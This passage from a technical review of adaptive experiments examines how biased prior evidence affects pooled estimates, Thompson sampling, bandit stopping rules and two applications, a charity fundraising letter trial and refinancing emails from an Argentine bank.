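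The worst relative loss increases with the size of the experiment. The maximum relative error is about 1.7 at N = 100 and about 2.7 at N = ν = 10,000, with the diffuse source still at ν = 1. The diffuse source predicts the sample mean much less precisely than an accurate source of that size would, so a wrong source can be further away, in standard errors, before it loses its weight. At N = 10,000 the sample mean has a standard error of only 0.01, so the actual error is tiny and would not matter to most cities. Still, more data do not remove the need to choose between a larger gain and a smaller worst loss.

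Oberst and colleagues find the same gap in other large-sample theories of combined estimators. Results for very small biases describe the gain from borrowing, and results for very large ones describe how well a method recovers. Borrowing starts to hurt, and later hurts most, between these extremes, where the bias is comparable to the standard error.

Finan and Pouzo's 2022 abstract lists "robustness to any source that is not externally valid" among the method's finite-sample properties. This description is fair if robustness means that a wrong source can do only limited damage, but it misleads readers who think it means that adding a wrong source does no harm.

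### Why borrowing does not give a better test

Drug regulators usually judge a trial by its *type I error rate*, the chance of declaring a useless treatment effective, and its *power*, the chance of detecting an effective one. Kopp-Schneider, Calderazzo and Wiesenfarth (2019) proved in *Power gains by using external information in clinical trials* that even a method that borrows only from sources that fit the data typically cannot raise power without raising the type I error rate.

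Their proof treats the past data as fixed, since those data are already known. Any borrowing rule, however complicated, then amounts to a list of new results that count as success. For many standard problems, statisticians know the *uniformly most powerful* test, which has the highest power among all tests with a given type I error rate, at every effect size for which the treatment works. A borrowing rule with the same error rate is one of those tests, so it cannot have higher power.

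They illustrate this with a trial of 40 children, in which a response rate of 20 percent would be too low to be of interest. Without other evidence, a test at the 5 percent level requires at least 13 children to respond. If 12 of 40 adults responded to the same treatment, a power prior that gives the adult results half weight lowers the requirement to 12 children. Three other methods lower it to 11: an equal mixture of the adult evidence and a vague prior, test-then-pool with a preliminary test at the 20 percent level, and a power prior whose discount is set from the data. The power column gives each method's power when the true response rate among children is 30 percent.

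| Responses required | Type I error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4% | 42% |
| 12 | 9% | 56% |
| 11 | 16% | 69% |

An analyst without the adult data could get any of these rows by changing the requirement. If the type I error rate must be at most 5 percent, every reasonable borrowing method has to return to the threshold of 13 responses, and the adult data have no effect. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues construct an unreasonable method that does worse, which borrows only when the adult and child response rates are identical. To keep its error rate below 5 percent, it has to declare success with 12 responses or with 16 or more, but not with 13, 14 or 15.

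To judge fairly whether borrowing raises power, Kopp-Schneider, Wiesenfarth and Calderazzo (2023), in *Simulating and reporting frequentist operating characteristics of clinical trials*, recommend comparing the borrowing method with a test that uses only the new data and is run at the borrowing method's higher type I error rate.

Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects*, made this comparison in simulations based on six drugs tested in adults and then in children. Differences in power were usually small, with occasional gains and some larger losses for methods that adapt to the data. Borrowing reduced the mean squared error when adults and children had similar effects, but this advantage shrank as the effects diverged. Test-then-pool often performed poorly. No method was best on every measure, but commensurate priors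 with well-chosen settings gave the best balance, and a power prior with a fixed discount was competitive even though it cannot adapt.

The theorem has an exception for basket trials. *How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (2026) explains that no single test is most powerful against every possible combination of effects across the diseases, so a designer can raise power for the combinations she considers likely. The results from the other diseases are also random when she designs the trial, whereas the results of a published study are fixed. A city that tests a programme in several districts at once is in a similar position.

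Kopp-Schneider and colleagues argue that strict control of the type I error rate is the wrong requirement for anyone who has relevant past evidence, because it guards against a useless treatment as if nothing were known about it. If the adult evidence makes it unlikely that the treatment is useless in children, borrowing that evidence can reduce the overall chance of a wrong decision, even though it raises the false positive rate. The FDA's 2010 guidance on medical devices allows a reasonable increase in the type I error rate for this reason, according to *Coping with Information Loss and the Use of Auxiliary Sources of Data* (2022).

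How much the type I error rate can reasonably increase also depends on the data. Calderazzo, Wiesenfarth and colleagues (2025), in *Principled type I error rate inflation in two-arm clinical trial designs*, propose a rule that links the permitted increase to the observed conflict between past and present results. A regulator can then discuss the permitted error directly, without working out what a mixture weight implies.

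The city has even less reason to insist on 5 percent. Its aim is to choose the better option, and rejecting a good programme harms its residents as much as adopting an equally bad one. But borrowing works by moving the threshold for adoption, and a wrong source moves it in the wrong direction.

### When a wrong estimate changes the choice

Suppose again that the city knows that the mean outcome without the programme is 1.0. The true mean with the programme is 1.15, and 100 people try it. The sample mean falls below 1.0 in 6.7 percent of experiments, so a city that ignores its source wrongly rejects the programme that often.

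A city that pools adopts the programme if

N·(m − 1.0) + ν·(ζ − 1.0) > 0

The source adds a fixed amount to the evidence. This amount is positive if ζ is above 1.0, which makes adoption more likely, and negative if ζ is below 1.0, which makes rejection more likely. So for any conviction and any size of bias, pooling reduces the chance of a wrong choice when the source alone favours the right option and increases it when the source favours the wrong one. The table shows how often the city wrongly rejects the programme when the source has ν = 100, except in the last column, which again uses a diffuse source with ν = 1 and the correct mean.

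| Source's estimate | Bias | Always pool | Average with a diffuse source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50 | 0.35 too high | practically 0 | 6% |
| 1.15 | none | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1.05 | 0.1 too low | 2% | 3% |
| 0.95 | 0.2 too low | 16% | 13% |
| 0.80 | 0.35 too low | 69% | 22% |
| 0.55 | 0.6 too low | 99.9% | 8% |

The sources at 1.50 and 0.80 are equally biased and give the same mean squared error, which is 3.3 times that of the sample alone when they are pooled. But the source at 1.50 nearly eliminates wrong rejections, while the source at 0.80 causes them in more than two-thirds of experiments. Averaging protects the city from most of the damage at 0.80, but it also removes nearly all of the accidental benefit at 1.50, because it gives a source less weight the further it is from the data in either direction.

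The optimistic source leads to the right answer at 1.50 only by luck. If the programme were harmful, with a true mean of 0.85, the same source would push the city towards adopting it. The city cannot justify keeping the source by pointing to the right answer at 1.50, because it would need to know that answer first.

How much bias the city can tolerate depends on the size of the true effect. If the true mean were 1.5, a source that was 0.35 too low would still correctly favour the programme. Bias is most likely to reverse the ranking when the options are nearly equal, and a wrong choice then does little harm. In the example, each person who misses the programme loses 0.15, so a 22 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it means an average loss of 0.033 per person, compared with 0.010 when the city uses only the sample. A reversal after the experiment has stopped does more harm when many people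 will receive the chosen option.

If neither arm's mean is known, a bias that both arms share cancels under pooling only if the source has the same share of the estimate in each arm. Suppose the control arm has 100 people with an average of 1.00, and the treatment arm has 25 people with an average of 0.95. The source has ν = 100 in each arm and is 0.3 too high in both, with estimates of 1.30 and 1.25. The control is 0.05 higher in both the experiment and the source. But the pooled estimates are 1.15 for the control and 1.19 for the treatment, so the city chooses the treatment.

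The source's inflated level raises the estimate for the smaller arm more, which creates an apparent effect of 0.09 in favour of the treatment. Adaptive experiments often produce arms this unequal in size. If the city instead enters the source as an estimate of the difference between the arms, the shared bias cancels out before the analysis, and the pooled effect estimate is −0.05.

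## Assigning treatments and stopping the experiment

In a sequential experiment, the current estimates help determine who gets which treatment and when the experiment ends. Misleading prior evidence can therefore prevent the experiment from collecting the data that would have corrected those estimates.

### A prior that prevents its own correction

In a footnote, Finan and Pouzo describe a policymaker with a self-confirming prior, who wrongly believes that treatment B does harm and so never assigns it. Given this prior, that is her best policy, which is why Finan and Pouzo do not recommend the rule that maximises her expected payoff.

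Averaging several sources does not solve the problem. The posterior weights depend on outcomes in the arm, so they stay at their starting values until somebody is assigned to it. Suppose the city knows that the mean without the programme is 1.0, and gives equal starting weights to a foreign trial with ζ = 1.0, a local study with ζ = 1.5 and a diffuse source with ζ = 0. The average is 0.83, so a city that always assigns the arm that looks best will never try the programme, even though neither study puts its mean below 1.0. The centre of the diffuse source would hardly matter after 25 people had entered the programme, but it determines whether anyone enters at all. If that source were centred on 1.0, the average would be 1.17 and the city would try the programme.

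A city with a correct but weak prior can still abandon the better option. Suppose the programme's true mean is 1.3 and the city's only source has ζ = 1.3 and ν = 1. If the first person's outcome is below 0.7, which happens 27 percent of the time, the estimate drops below 1.0 and the city abandons the programme for good. If the first person does well, a later run of poor outcomes can have the same effect. Over an unlimited number of people, the city abandons the better option more than half the time. With ν = 100, this almost never happens.

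### Two ways to keep exploring

The simplest remedy is *ε-greedy* assignment. With probability ε, the city picks an arm at random, and otherwise it assigns the arm with the highest averaged estimate. With two arms and ε = 0.2, the arm with the lower estimate still gets 10 percent of people. Setting ε to 1 gives an ordinary randomised trial.

*Thompson sampling* explores more where the city is less certain. For each new person, the city draws one value at random from its belief about each arm and assigns the arm with the highest draw. When the belief averages several sources, the city first picks a source with probability equal to its posterior weight, then draws from that source's posterior. In the earlier example, 25 people had an average of 1.1, and the weights were 0.74 for the foreign trial, 0.16 for the local study and 0.10 for the diffuse source. If the mean without the programme is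 known to be 1.0, the next person has about a 66 percent chance of getting the programme. Under ε-greedy assignment with ε = 0.2, the chance would be 90 percent, because the averaged estimate of 1.09 is above 1.0 and the size of the difference doesn't matter.

Averaging matters more for Thompson sampling than for the greedy rule. Suppose the only source has ζ = 0.8 and ν = 1,000. The chance that a draw exceeds 1.0 is less than one in a billion, so in practice the city will never try the programme. If the city adds an equally weighted diffuse source, centred on 1.0 with ν = 1, about a quarter of the first draws exceed 1.0. Once 25 people have tried the programme and averaged 1.3, the wrong source's weight has fallen to 20 percent.

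Finan and Pouzo also mention a softened version of the payoff-maximising rule. It gives every arm some chance of assignment, and the chance rises with the arm's expected payoff.

### How much exploration is enough

Finan and Pouzo's theorems depend on the assignment rule only through its *degree of exploration*, h, which is a high-probability lower bound on an arm's average chance of assignment up to a given stage. Under ε-greedy assignment with two arms, h is ε/2. The estimates approach the true means at least as fast as 1/(h²√t) shrinks, where t is the number of people so far. If h stays above some fixed value, this is the usual 1/√t rate. If h shrinks toward zero, their theorem guarantees learning only when h²√t grows without limit, so h must shrink more slowly than 1/t^(1/4).

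That condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The number of people assigned to an arm only has to keep growing at a useful pace. The table shows the expected number of people in an arm if its chance of assignment at stage t follows different paths.

| Chance of assignment at stage t | Among 10,000 people | Among 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 50,000 |
| 1/√t | 199 | 1,999 |
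| 1/t | 10 | 14 |
| 1/t² | 2 | 2 |

If the chance of exploring is 1/√t, the theorem's condition fails, but 199 people are enough to estimate the mean with a standard error of 0.07. If the chance is 1/t², exploration effectively ends after one or two people, and a mistaken belief can last forever.

The 2022 version states that Thompson sampling with bounded outcomes keeps every arm's chance of being assigned above a fixed minimum, but this cannot be true indefinitely. If a worse arm kept a fixed share of people, the city would eventually know both means almost exactly, and the worse arm would then almost never have the higher draw. Thompson sampling can still find the best arm, but it stops refining its estimates of the others. This is a problem for a city that must publish an accurate effect, though not for one that only wants to choose well.

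In Finan and Pouzo's simulations, too little exploration made estimates less accurate. The true means were 1.0 and 1.3, as in the 2026 simulations, and the sources were correct but diffuse. After 1,000 people, the estimate for the worse arm was off by more than 0.1 about half the time with ε = 0.1 and almost never with ε = 0.9. Ordinary sampling error explains the difference, since the worse arm gets about 50 people when ε = 0.1 and at least 450 when ε = 0.9.

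Exploration also lowers participants' outcomes. Once the city has identified the better arm, each person loses 0.3 × ε/2 on average, which is 0.015 when ε = 0.1 and 0.135 when ε = 0.9. Average outcomes in the simulations therefore fell steeply as ε rose.

### The stopping rule

Finan and Pouzo's experiment runs for a minimum number of people, B. After that, it stops as soon as the leading arm's estimate exceeds every other arm's by more than a cutoff. For two arms and one source, the cutoff in the 2024 version is

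cutoff = γ√t/(N₁ + ν₁) + γ√t/(N₂ + ν₂)

where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of people in the arms, ν₁ and ν₂ are the source's convictions about them, and γ sets how cautious the rule is. With several sources, each arm's term is an average over the sources, using their posterior weights.

Suppose γ is 2 and each arm has 100 people. The cutoff is 0.56 with a diffuse source (ν = 1) and 0.16 with a confident one (ν = 250). If the estimates are 0.3 apart, the city with the confident source can stop now, while the other city needs about 700 people in all. This saving makes past evidence attractive in a sequential experiment.

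The formula includes the source's conviction but not its bias, so a source with high conviction lowers the cutoff whether or not it is biased. With ν = 250 and equal arms, the cutoff never rises above 0.18, however many people take part. At the start it is close to zero, because √t is small while ν is already large. At that stage, only the minimum B prevents the city from stopping because of the source alone.

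A source with ν = 250 might put the control at 1.3 and the programme at 1.0 when the true means are the reverse. After 50 people in each arm, with sample averages equal to the true means, the estimates are 1.25 for the control and 1.05 for the programme. The gap of 0.20 exceeds the cutoff of 0.13, so the city stops and rejects the better option. If the city had continued, the data would have outweighed the source after 250 people per arm.

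### The bound on mistakes

Finan and Pouzo write that past evidence may let a policymaker stop sooner "without increasing the risk of adopting the incorrect treatment". Their main bound supports this only if every source is unbiased or errs in favour of the truly best arm, by overestimating it or underestimating the others. Bias in such sources cannot make a worse arm look best, so a mistake requires an unusually large sampling error. This excludes the source that reverses the ranking, and a city cannot check whether the condition holds without knowing which arm is best.

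Another result covers sets that contain both badly biased sources and an unbiased one. If the biased sources are far enough from the truth, the bound is close to the one for the unbiased source alone. The guarantee again does not cover moderately biased sources, which do the most damage to estimates in a fixed trial.

The two versions of the paper also bound different chances of error. A corollary in the 2022 version limits the total chance of ending with the wrong arm, whenever the experiment stops. The 2024 corollary limits the chance of stopping with the wrong arm at each single stopping time. These chances add up, because an experiment can stop only once. If an experiment can stop anywhere from the 100th to the 1,000th person, a 0.05 percent chance at each point would be well within a 5 percent limit but would add up to 45 percent. A city that wants to know how often it will choose wrongly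 needs a bound on the total chance, as in the 2022 version.

However, covering every possible stopping time requires a larger experiment, because the 2022 cutoff includes an additional factor of log t. With two equal arms, a minimum of 100 people, a 5 percent tolerance and only diffuse sources, the cutoff stays above 0.3 until about 40,000 people have participated. The simulated experiments had a true difference of 0.3 and usually ended within 1,000 people, so they must have used a much lower cutoff. Their mistake rate was below 1 percent at every ε, which is encouraging evidence about the rule in that setting, but the theorem does not guarantee that rate.

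### Simulated mistakes and payoffs

To see how biased sources affect the final choice, Finan and Pouzo gave the policymaker a source with ν = 250 that overestimated the control and underestimated the treatment by the same amount, and set ε at 0.5. As long as the bias was below 0.15 per arm, the source's ranking of the arms was still correct and mistakes stayed below 1 percent. Beyond 0.15 the ranking reversed, and a policymaker who relied on this source alone chose the wrong arm more often as the bias grew, and almost every time by a bias of 0.3 per arm.

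When she averaged the biased source with a second one, her mistake rate stayed close to her rate with the second source alone. Finan and Pouzo take this as evidence of robustness. But the second source was exactly right in both arms and also had ν = 250, so the test shows that averaging can pick out a correct, confident source when the set contains one.

The earlier example, with 50 people in each arm, shows how much depends on this.

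| Sources in the set | Weight of the biased source | Lead of the better arm | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased source only | 1 | −0.20 | 0.13 |
| Biased and correct, both ν = 250 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Biased and diffuse (ν = 1, right means) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.46 |

In the second row, the city stops with the right answer. In the third, the biased source keeps half the weight and almost cancels the true difference, but the diffuse source raises the cutoff enough to keep the experiment going. A diffuse source therefore also protects the city by delaying the decision. It does not produce the early finish in the simulation.

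Finan and Pouzo also calculated a total payoff, the sum of discounted outcomes during and after the experiment minus costs. It rose as ε increased to about 0.38, then fell. With less exploration the experiment took too long, and with more, too many people got the worse arm. Increasing ε above 0.5 barely shortened the experiment. The figure of 0.38 depends on the chosen costs and on a discount factor of 0.994, under which an outcome 115 people later counts half as much. Finan and Pouzo call the value arbitrary and conjecture only that some intermediate amount of exploration is usually best.

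### Thompson sampling with a wrong prior

Computer scientists study the same assignment problem under the name *multi-armed bandit*, after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, asked how much Thompson sampling loses when its prior is slightly wrong. They measure the error by the *total variation distance* between the true prior and the one in use, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event. If the arms' means differ by at most R, then over H people

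loss in total outcomes ≤ 2 × H² × distance × R

In the proof, the wrong prior changes the choice of arm at each stage with a probability of at most twice the distance. Over H stages, the chance that it changes at least one choice is therefore at most 2H times the distance, and the resulting loss is at most R for each of the H people. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct problems with many arms in which the loss grows with H², so nobody can improve the general bound by more than a constant factor.

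This bound is reassuring only for short experiments and small errors. With R = 1 and a distance of 1 percent, the loss over 10 people is at most 2, out of a possible 10. Over 50 people, the bound is 50, which is the largest possible loss. Moving the centre of a normal prior with ν = 100 by only 0.01 creates a distance of 4 percent.

The bound is also an average over many problems drawn from the true prior. Simchowitz and colleagues have in mind something like a news website that gets a stream of new readers and can recommend only a few articles to each. Such a site can estimate the prior from earlier readers. In one of their simulations, with six arms and ten rounds per problem, learning how the arms' means were correlated improved results considerably over learning only their averages. A city with one programme faces a single unknown truth and has no such stream of problems from which to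 estimate the prior.

A prior that gives the truth some probability eventually becomes harmless, but this can take a very long time. The source with ζ = 0.8 and ν = 1,000 does not rule out a true mean of 1.3, but Thompson sampling with that source alone would lose 0.3 per person for as long as any real programme lasts.

### No reliable gain without a bound on the bias

Cheung and Lyu (2024), in *Leveraging (Biased) Information*, prove that, without outside knowledge of the bias, no algorithm can benefit from past data when they fit and still do as well as a method that ignores them when they don't. Their benchmark is the *upper confidence bound* method, or UCB, which ignores past data. It calculates the highest plausible mean for each arm and assigns the arm with the highest value. This favors arms that few people have tried, because their means are more uncertain.

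The proof compares two situations with identical past data. Suppose those data show, without sampling error, a mean outcome of 1.0 for the control and 0.9 for the programme. The programme's mean is still 0.9 in the first situation but is now 1.1 in the second. Suppose also that a method that ignored the past data would try the programme on 400 of the 10,000 people the city has to treat before giving up on it. To gain from the past data in the first situation, the city must try it on fewer people, say 20. That spares 380 people a loss of 0.1 each, or 38 in total.

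But the city does not know which situation it is in, and a sample of 20 people is too small to settle the question. If the true mean is 1.1, their average will still fall below 1.0 about a third of the time. A city that then drops the programme loses 0.1 for almost every remaining person, nearly 1,000 in total. Any method that saves enough in the first situation must carry a risk of this kind of loss in the second. More past data would not help, because the city is unsure whether the past data apply to it.

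Despite this result, a Bayesian who has the right probabilities will gain on average from using the past data if the second situation is rare enough. But no method can both gain when the data apply and guarantee doing no worse than UCB when they do not. This limit also applies to Finan and Pouzo's method. With ε-greedy assignment and a constant ε, it protects against a wrong source by continuing to give some people the worse arm.

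The limit also remains if we judge sources by their results instead of their fit to the data. *Bandit Algorithms for Policy Learning* (Kitagawa and Rowley, 2024) studies a method that treats each possible assignment rule as an "expert" and gives more influence to rules whose recommendations have worked well. The method needs no priors, but its performance is guaranteed only relative to the best rule on the list, and the bound on its total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of people. In simulations based on an American job-training study, the welfare gain was limited, which Kitagawa and Rowley attribute to large differences in how individuals responded.

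### Methods that use a bound

If the city can say that a source's bias is at most V, it can do better. Cheung and Lyu's method, MIN-UCB, calculates two upper limits for each arm and uses the smaller. One comes from the new data alone, and the other comes from the new and past data pooled, plus an allowance for bias equal to V times the past data's share of the pooled sample. Using the smaller limit is safe as long as the bias is no more than V, because both limits are then valid.

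For example, suppose 25 people have averaged 1.1 and a past trial of 100 people averaged 1.0. If we use two standard errors for simplicity, the limit from the new data is 1.50. The pooled average is 1.02. Adding 0.18 for two standard errors and 0.08 for the allowance, with V = 0.1, gives a pooled limit of 1.28. The city uses the pooled limit because it is lower. If V were 0.5, the pooled limit would be 1.60 and the city would ignore the past trial.

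Yang, Tan and Cheung (2025), in *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data*, extend both results to experiments that stop and select the best arm. They prove that without a bound on the bias, any method that finishes sooner when past data are helpful must sometimes take longer than one that ignores them. Their method, LUCB-H, stops when the leading arm's lower confidence limit is above every other arm's upper limit, with the same allowance for bias in both limits.

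The benefit of past data depends on the direction of their bias as well as its size. The table shows how many of 1,000 past observations on the worse arm count towards each method's guarantee when that arm is worse by 0.3 and V is 0.1.

| Past average for the worse arm | MIN-UCB | LUCB-H |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 too low | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct | 444 | 0 |
| 0.1 too high | 111 | 0 |

Data that are too pessimistic about a bad arm help the city drop it. The guaranteed savings are smaller when the data are perfectly accurate, because the city must allow for the possibility that they are too pessimistic. In both cases, the actual savings may be larger than the guarantee.

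In simulations with five arms, LUCB-H took about as long as the version without past data when the past data were misleading, and considerably less time when they were helpful. But the helpful data underestimated each inferior arm by 0.2, exactly the bound first given to the method, which is the most favourable case possible (the top row of the table). The gain shrank when Yang and colleagues loosened the bound, and they did not report a case in which the past data were correct.

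A city could add the same allowance to Finan and Pouzo's stopping rule. In the example with the reversed ranking, past data make up five-sixths of each arm's pooled sample, so a V of 0.1 in both arms would raise the cutoff from 0.13 to 0.30, and the false lead of 0.20 would no longer end the experiment. With a correct source, the experiment could still end at about that point. But a V of 0.3 would raise the cutoff to 0.63, and the experiment would have to run longer even with a correct source. Early stopping would therefore depend on V, and whoever chose V would have to justify it.

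### Thompson sampling and directional bounds

Taking the lower of two values works for UCB because both are deliberately optimistic. Thompson sampling draws can fall on either side of the true mean, so always taking the lower draw could make the city neglect the best arm. *Sample-Mean Anchored Thompson Sampling for Offline-to-Online Learning with Distribution Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) solves this by taking the median of three numbers: the average of the new data, a draw based on the new data alone, and a draw that includes the past data.

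Suppose the new average is 1.10 and the draw from the new data is 1.35. If the draw that includes past data is 1.20, the median of the three is 1.20. If that draw is −2, the median is 1.10, and if it is 5, the median is 1.35. Past data can therefore move the result only between the new average and the new draw. However, if the past data are too pessimistic, a best arm with unlucky early outcomes could get stuck at its low average. To prevent this, Li and colleagues raise the draw that includes past data by an allowance for bias, which again requires a known V. Their guarantee improves with past data on the best arm as well as on the worse ones, which is an advantage over MIN-UCB when earlier programmes mostly used the option that worked. The method also did better than the UCB-based ones throughout their experiments.

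A single bound on the error in past data can be too crude when outcomes depend on people's characteristics. Past data may be right about how the effect varies with age but wrong about how it varies with income. Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*, prove that a bound on the total error across all characteristics can leave a city with nearly as much to learn as if it had no past data, because the error may lie where it affects the choice between arms. They instead use a separate bound for each direction in which the past data could be wrong. When these bounds are unknown, their method estimates them from past and new data as the experiment proceeds, and has a separate guarantee for that case. They note that outcomes from the assigned arms do not identify the bounds without further assumptions.

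The same idea applies when a foreign trial's treatment effect matches the city's but its baseline does not. The city could allow for a large bias in the outcome level that both arms share and a small bias in the difference between the arms.

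## Applications to charity letters and bank emails

Finan and Pouzo have applied their method to real data twice. First they simulated experiments from the results of a finished fundraising trial, so they knew which arm was better. Then a bank in Argentina, which didn't know which emails were best, used their algorithm to choose which ones to send.

### Simulated fundraising letters

The fundraising data come from a trial by the economists Karlan and List. In December 2009 they sent 51,971 letters to past donors of a charity that works on international development and poverty. Some letters offered a limited-time grant from the Gates Foundation of two dollars for every dollar given. The offer raised the average amount given per letter by 38 percent.

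For the simulation in their 2022 version, Finan and Pouzo kept only the 346 people who gave something, 121 without the offer and 225 with it. The outcome was the logarithm of the gift, with true means of 3.34 and 3.56, respectively. In each period of a simulated experiment, the algorithm chose a letter and drew one gift at random from the real gifts for that letter. An experiment could stop after 100 periods and had to end by 600.

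The policymaker had five sources: Karlan and List's 2005 trial and their companion experiment, each in a confident and a diffuse version, and an empty source with a mean of zero. The weights are averages over 1,000 simulated experiments with ε = 0.3.

| Source | Control: ζ (ν) | Weight | Gates offer: ζ (ν) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 trial | 3.42 (782) | 0.646 | 3.44 (252) | 0.869 |
| 2005 trial, diffuse | 3.42 (0.01) | 0.014 | 3.44 (0.01) | 0.041 |
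| Companion experiment | 3.11 (284) | 0.313 | 3.27 (223) | 0.012 |
| Companion experiment, diffuse | 3.11 (0.01) | 0.014 | 3.27 (0.01) | 0.014 |
| Empty source | 0 (0.01) | 0.013 | 0 (0.01) | 0.038 |

The last column adds up to only 0.974, probably because the weight for the diffuse companion source is misprinted. That weight should be close to those of the other two diffuse sources.

### Shorter experiments, slightly higher payoffs

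The next table compares three designs. The ranges cover values of ε from 0.2 to 0.35, and the payoff is the sum of the logged gifts over 600 periods, including those after the experiment stopped.

| Design | Average stopping period | Mistakes | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed trial | 600 | 0.6% | 2,072 |
| Adaptive, without priors | 509 to 549 | 2.2% to 3.3% | 2,111 to 2,117 |
| Adaptive, with five priors | 172 to 198 | 2.4% to 2.9% | 2,125 to 2,128 |

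Prior evidence shortened the adaptive experiment by about two-thirds without a clear change in the mistake rate. The reduction may be larger, because the 600-period limit cut short some of the experiments without priors. However, mistakes were more than four times as common as in the fixed trial. The 2022 paper's concluding claim that the policymaker could stop sooner "without risk of making a mistake" is therefore too strong.

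The gain in payoffs was small. Finan and Pouzo point out that their method achieved 99 percent of the maximum possible payoff of 2,136, but always sending the worse letter would have earned about 2,004, or 94 percent. The adaptive design gained about 84 percent of the 132-point difference between the worst and best policies without priors, and about 93 percent with them. Most of the improvement over the fixed trial therefore came from adapting the assignment, not from the past evidence.

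The comparison also disadvantages the fixed trial, because the count ends in the same period as the trial and the charity never uses its result. Counting later gifts would help the fixed trial, which picks the wrong letter less often. But with a difference of 0.22 per gift, it would need about 12,000 more gifts to catch up, so stopping early does have an advantage in this setting.

Part of the time saved comes directly from the stopping rule, whose cutoff falls as the sources' conviction rises. Suppose that after 180 periods, 27 gifts have come from the control arm and 153 from the other. With the weights above, the past trials reduce the Gates letter's estimated lead from 0.22 to about 0.17. Under the 2024 formula, they also lower the cutoff to about a seventh of its value without priors, so the experiment can stop much sooner even though the estimated lead is smaller.

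This did little harm because both past trials ranked the Gates letter first, as the simulated data did. The simulation therefore could not show how often early stopping would lock in a wrong ranking. The main bound on mistakes did not cover the 2005 trial, because that trial overestimated the control mean and underestimated the treatment mean, but mistakes in the simulation still stayed below 3 percent.

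Leaving out the people who gave nothing makes the simulation less like a real campaign. Only about one letter in 150 brought a gift, so 183 periods correspond to roughly 27,000 letters. The offer may also have changed who gave, in which case the two groups of donors are not comparable. A charity deciding which letter to send would want to know the average amount raised per letter, including letters that brought no gift.

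### Refinancing emails in Argentina

The September 2024 version replaced the charity example with the bank experiment. Finan and Pouzo worked with a large private bank with more than 300,000 clients behind on their loans, most of them from lower-income households. The bank emailed these clients an offer to refinance, with a link to a representative. In early 2024 interest rates were above 100 percent, and the bank thought clients might respond better to an email that showed the monthly payment instead of the rate.

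A randomised trial in February 2024, with about 15,491 clients, found the opposite. Showing the interest rate in the email raised the click rate by 0.3 to 4.6 percentage points, depending on the region. In June, as interest rates fell below 50 percent, the bank repeated the comparison using the algorithm in three regions: the city of Buenos Aires, the southern part of greater Buenos Aires, and the north-west.

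Finan and Pouzo used the February click rates in the other regions as priors. As a stress test, they left out each region's own February result. They also added a diffuse source with a click rate of zero. The table lists the sources and their final weights in the city. Each source's conviction is its final precision minus the number of new emails.

| February source | Monthly payment: clicks (ν) | Weight | Interest rate: clicks (ν) | Weight |
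|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Buenos Aires | 4.3% (447) | 0.162 | 4.6% (548) | 0.157 |
| Western Buenos Aires | 3.0% (820) | 0.167 | 7.7% (939) | 0.159 |
| Southern Buenos Aires | 3.3% (1,032) | 0.167 | 6.7% (1,089) | 0.167 |
| Rest of Buenos Aires | 3.8% (1,238) | 0.167 | 5.6% (1,160) | 0.172 |
| North-east | 2.5% (1,289) | 0.168 | 6.4% (1,209) | 0.170 |
| North-west | 3.4% (1,685) | 0.169 | 6.4% (1,631) | 0.174 |
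| Diffuse source | 0 | 0.000 | 0 | 0.000 |

The algorithm used ε-greedy assignment with ε = 0.2 and a stopping rule meant to keep the chance of a mistake below 1 percent. The bank limited each experiment to 14 batches of emails.

| Region | Monthly payment: emails, clicks | Interest rate: emails, clicks | Final estimates | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City of Buenos Aires | 46, 2.2% | 248, 5.2% | 3.3% and 6.1% | Rule stopped it at 294 |
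| Southern Buenos Aires | 53, 1.9% | 313, 4.2% | 3.4% and 5.6% | Rule stopped it at 366 |
| North-west | 98, 5.1% | 811, 3.9% | 3.7% and 5.1% | Bank ended it at 909 |

In the first two regions, the algorithm recommended showing the interest rate. Finan and Pouzo calculate that detecting the observed difference in the city would have required at least 600 emails in a standard trial and more than 2,000 in the same adaptive design without priors. For southern Buenos Aires, the figures are 750 and 2,800.

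### How much the June emails contributed

These savings come almost entirely from counting February's recipients as if they had taken part in June. In the city, the February sources lowered the stopping cutoff to about a fourteenth of what it would have been with the new emails alone. The six regional sources put the interest-rate message ahead by an average of 2.8 points before the first new email went out, and the lead was 2.7 points after 294 emails.

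The new data were too few to support the decision by themselves. The click rates in the city correspond to one click from 46 monthly-payment emails and 13 from 248 emails with the other message, a difference of 3.1 points with a standard error of 2.6. Two more clicks on the monthly-payment emails would have put that message ahead in the June data, but the other message's lead in the final estimates would only have fallen to about 2.5 points.

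The north-west is the only place where the new data contradicted the sources. Finan and Pouzo write that clients there responded more to the monthly payment. But five clicks from 98 emails is weak evidence, and the difference of 1.2 points is only half its standard error. When the experiment ended, the estimates still favoured the interest rate, which may have been correct. The stopping rule worked well here, because the conflict narrowed the interest rate's lead and kept the experiment going.

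### Why the weights stayed equal

In the city, every regional source ended with a weight close to one-sixth. Finan and Pouzo attribute this to the similarity of the sources and the early stop. But the weights were also nearly equal in the north-west after 909 emails, ranging from 0.138 to 0.187 in the interest-rate arm.

A more important reason is that the algorithm treated the data as about 20 times noisier than they were, so large prediction errors had little effect on the weights. Recalculating the weights gives the published values if each click has a variance of 1, as the normal working model assumes, but at a click rate of 5 percent the variance is about 0.05. In the north-west, the western source predicted a click rate of 7.7 percent for the interest-rate message and the observed rate was 3.9 percent, yet the source still had a weight of 0.138.

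With a variance that fits the click rate, that source's weight would have fallen below 0.001. The northern source, which predicted 4.6 percent, would have had a weight of about 0.61 instead of 0.160. The interest-rate message's estimated lead would have halved, from 1.4 points to 0.7. The paper mentions a beta-distribution version of the method for yes-or-no outcomes, which would have avoided the problem.

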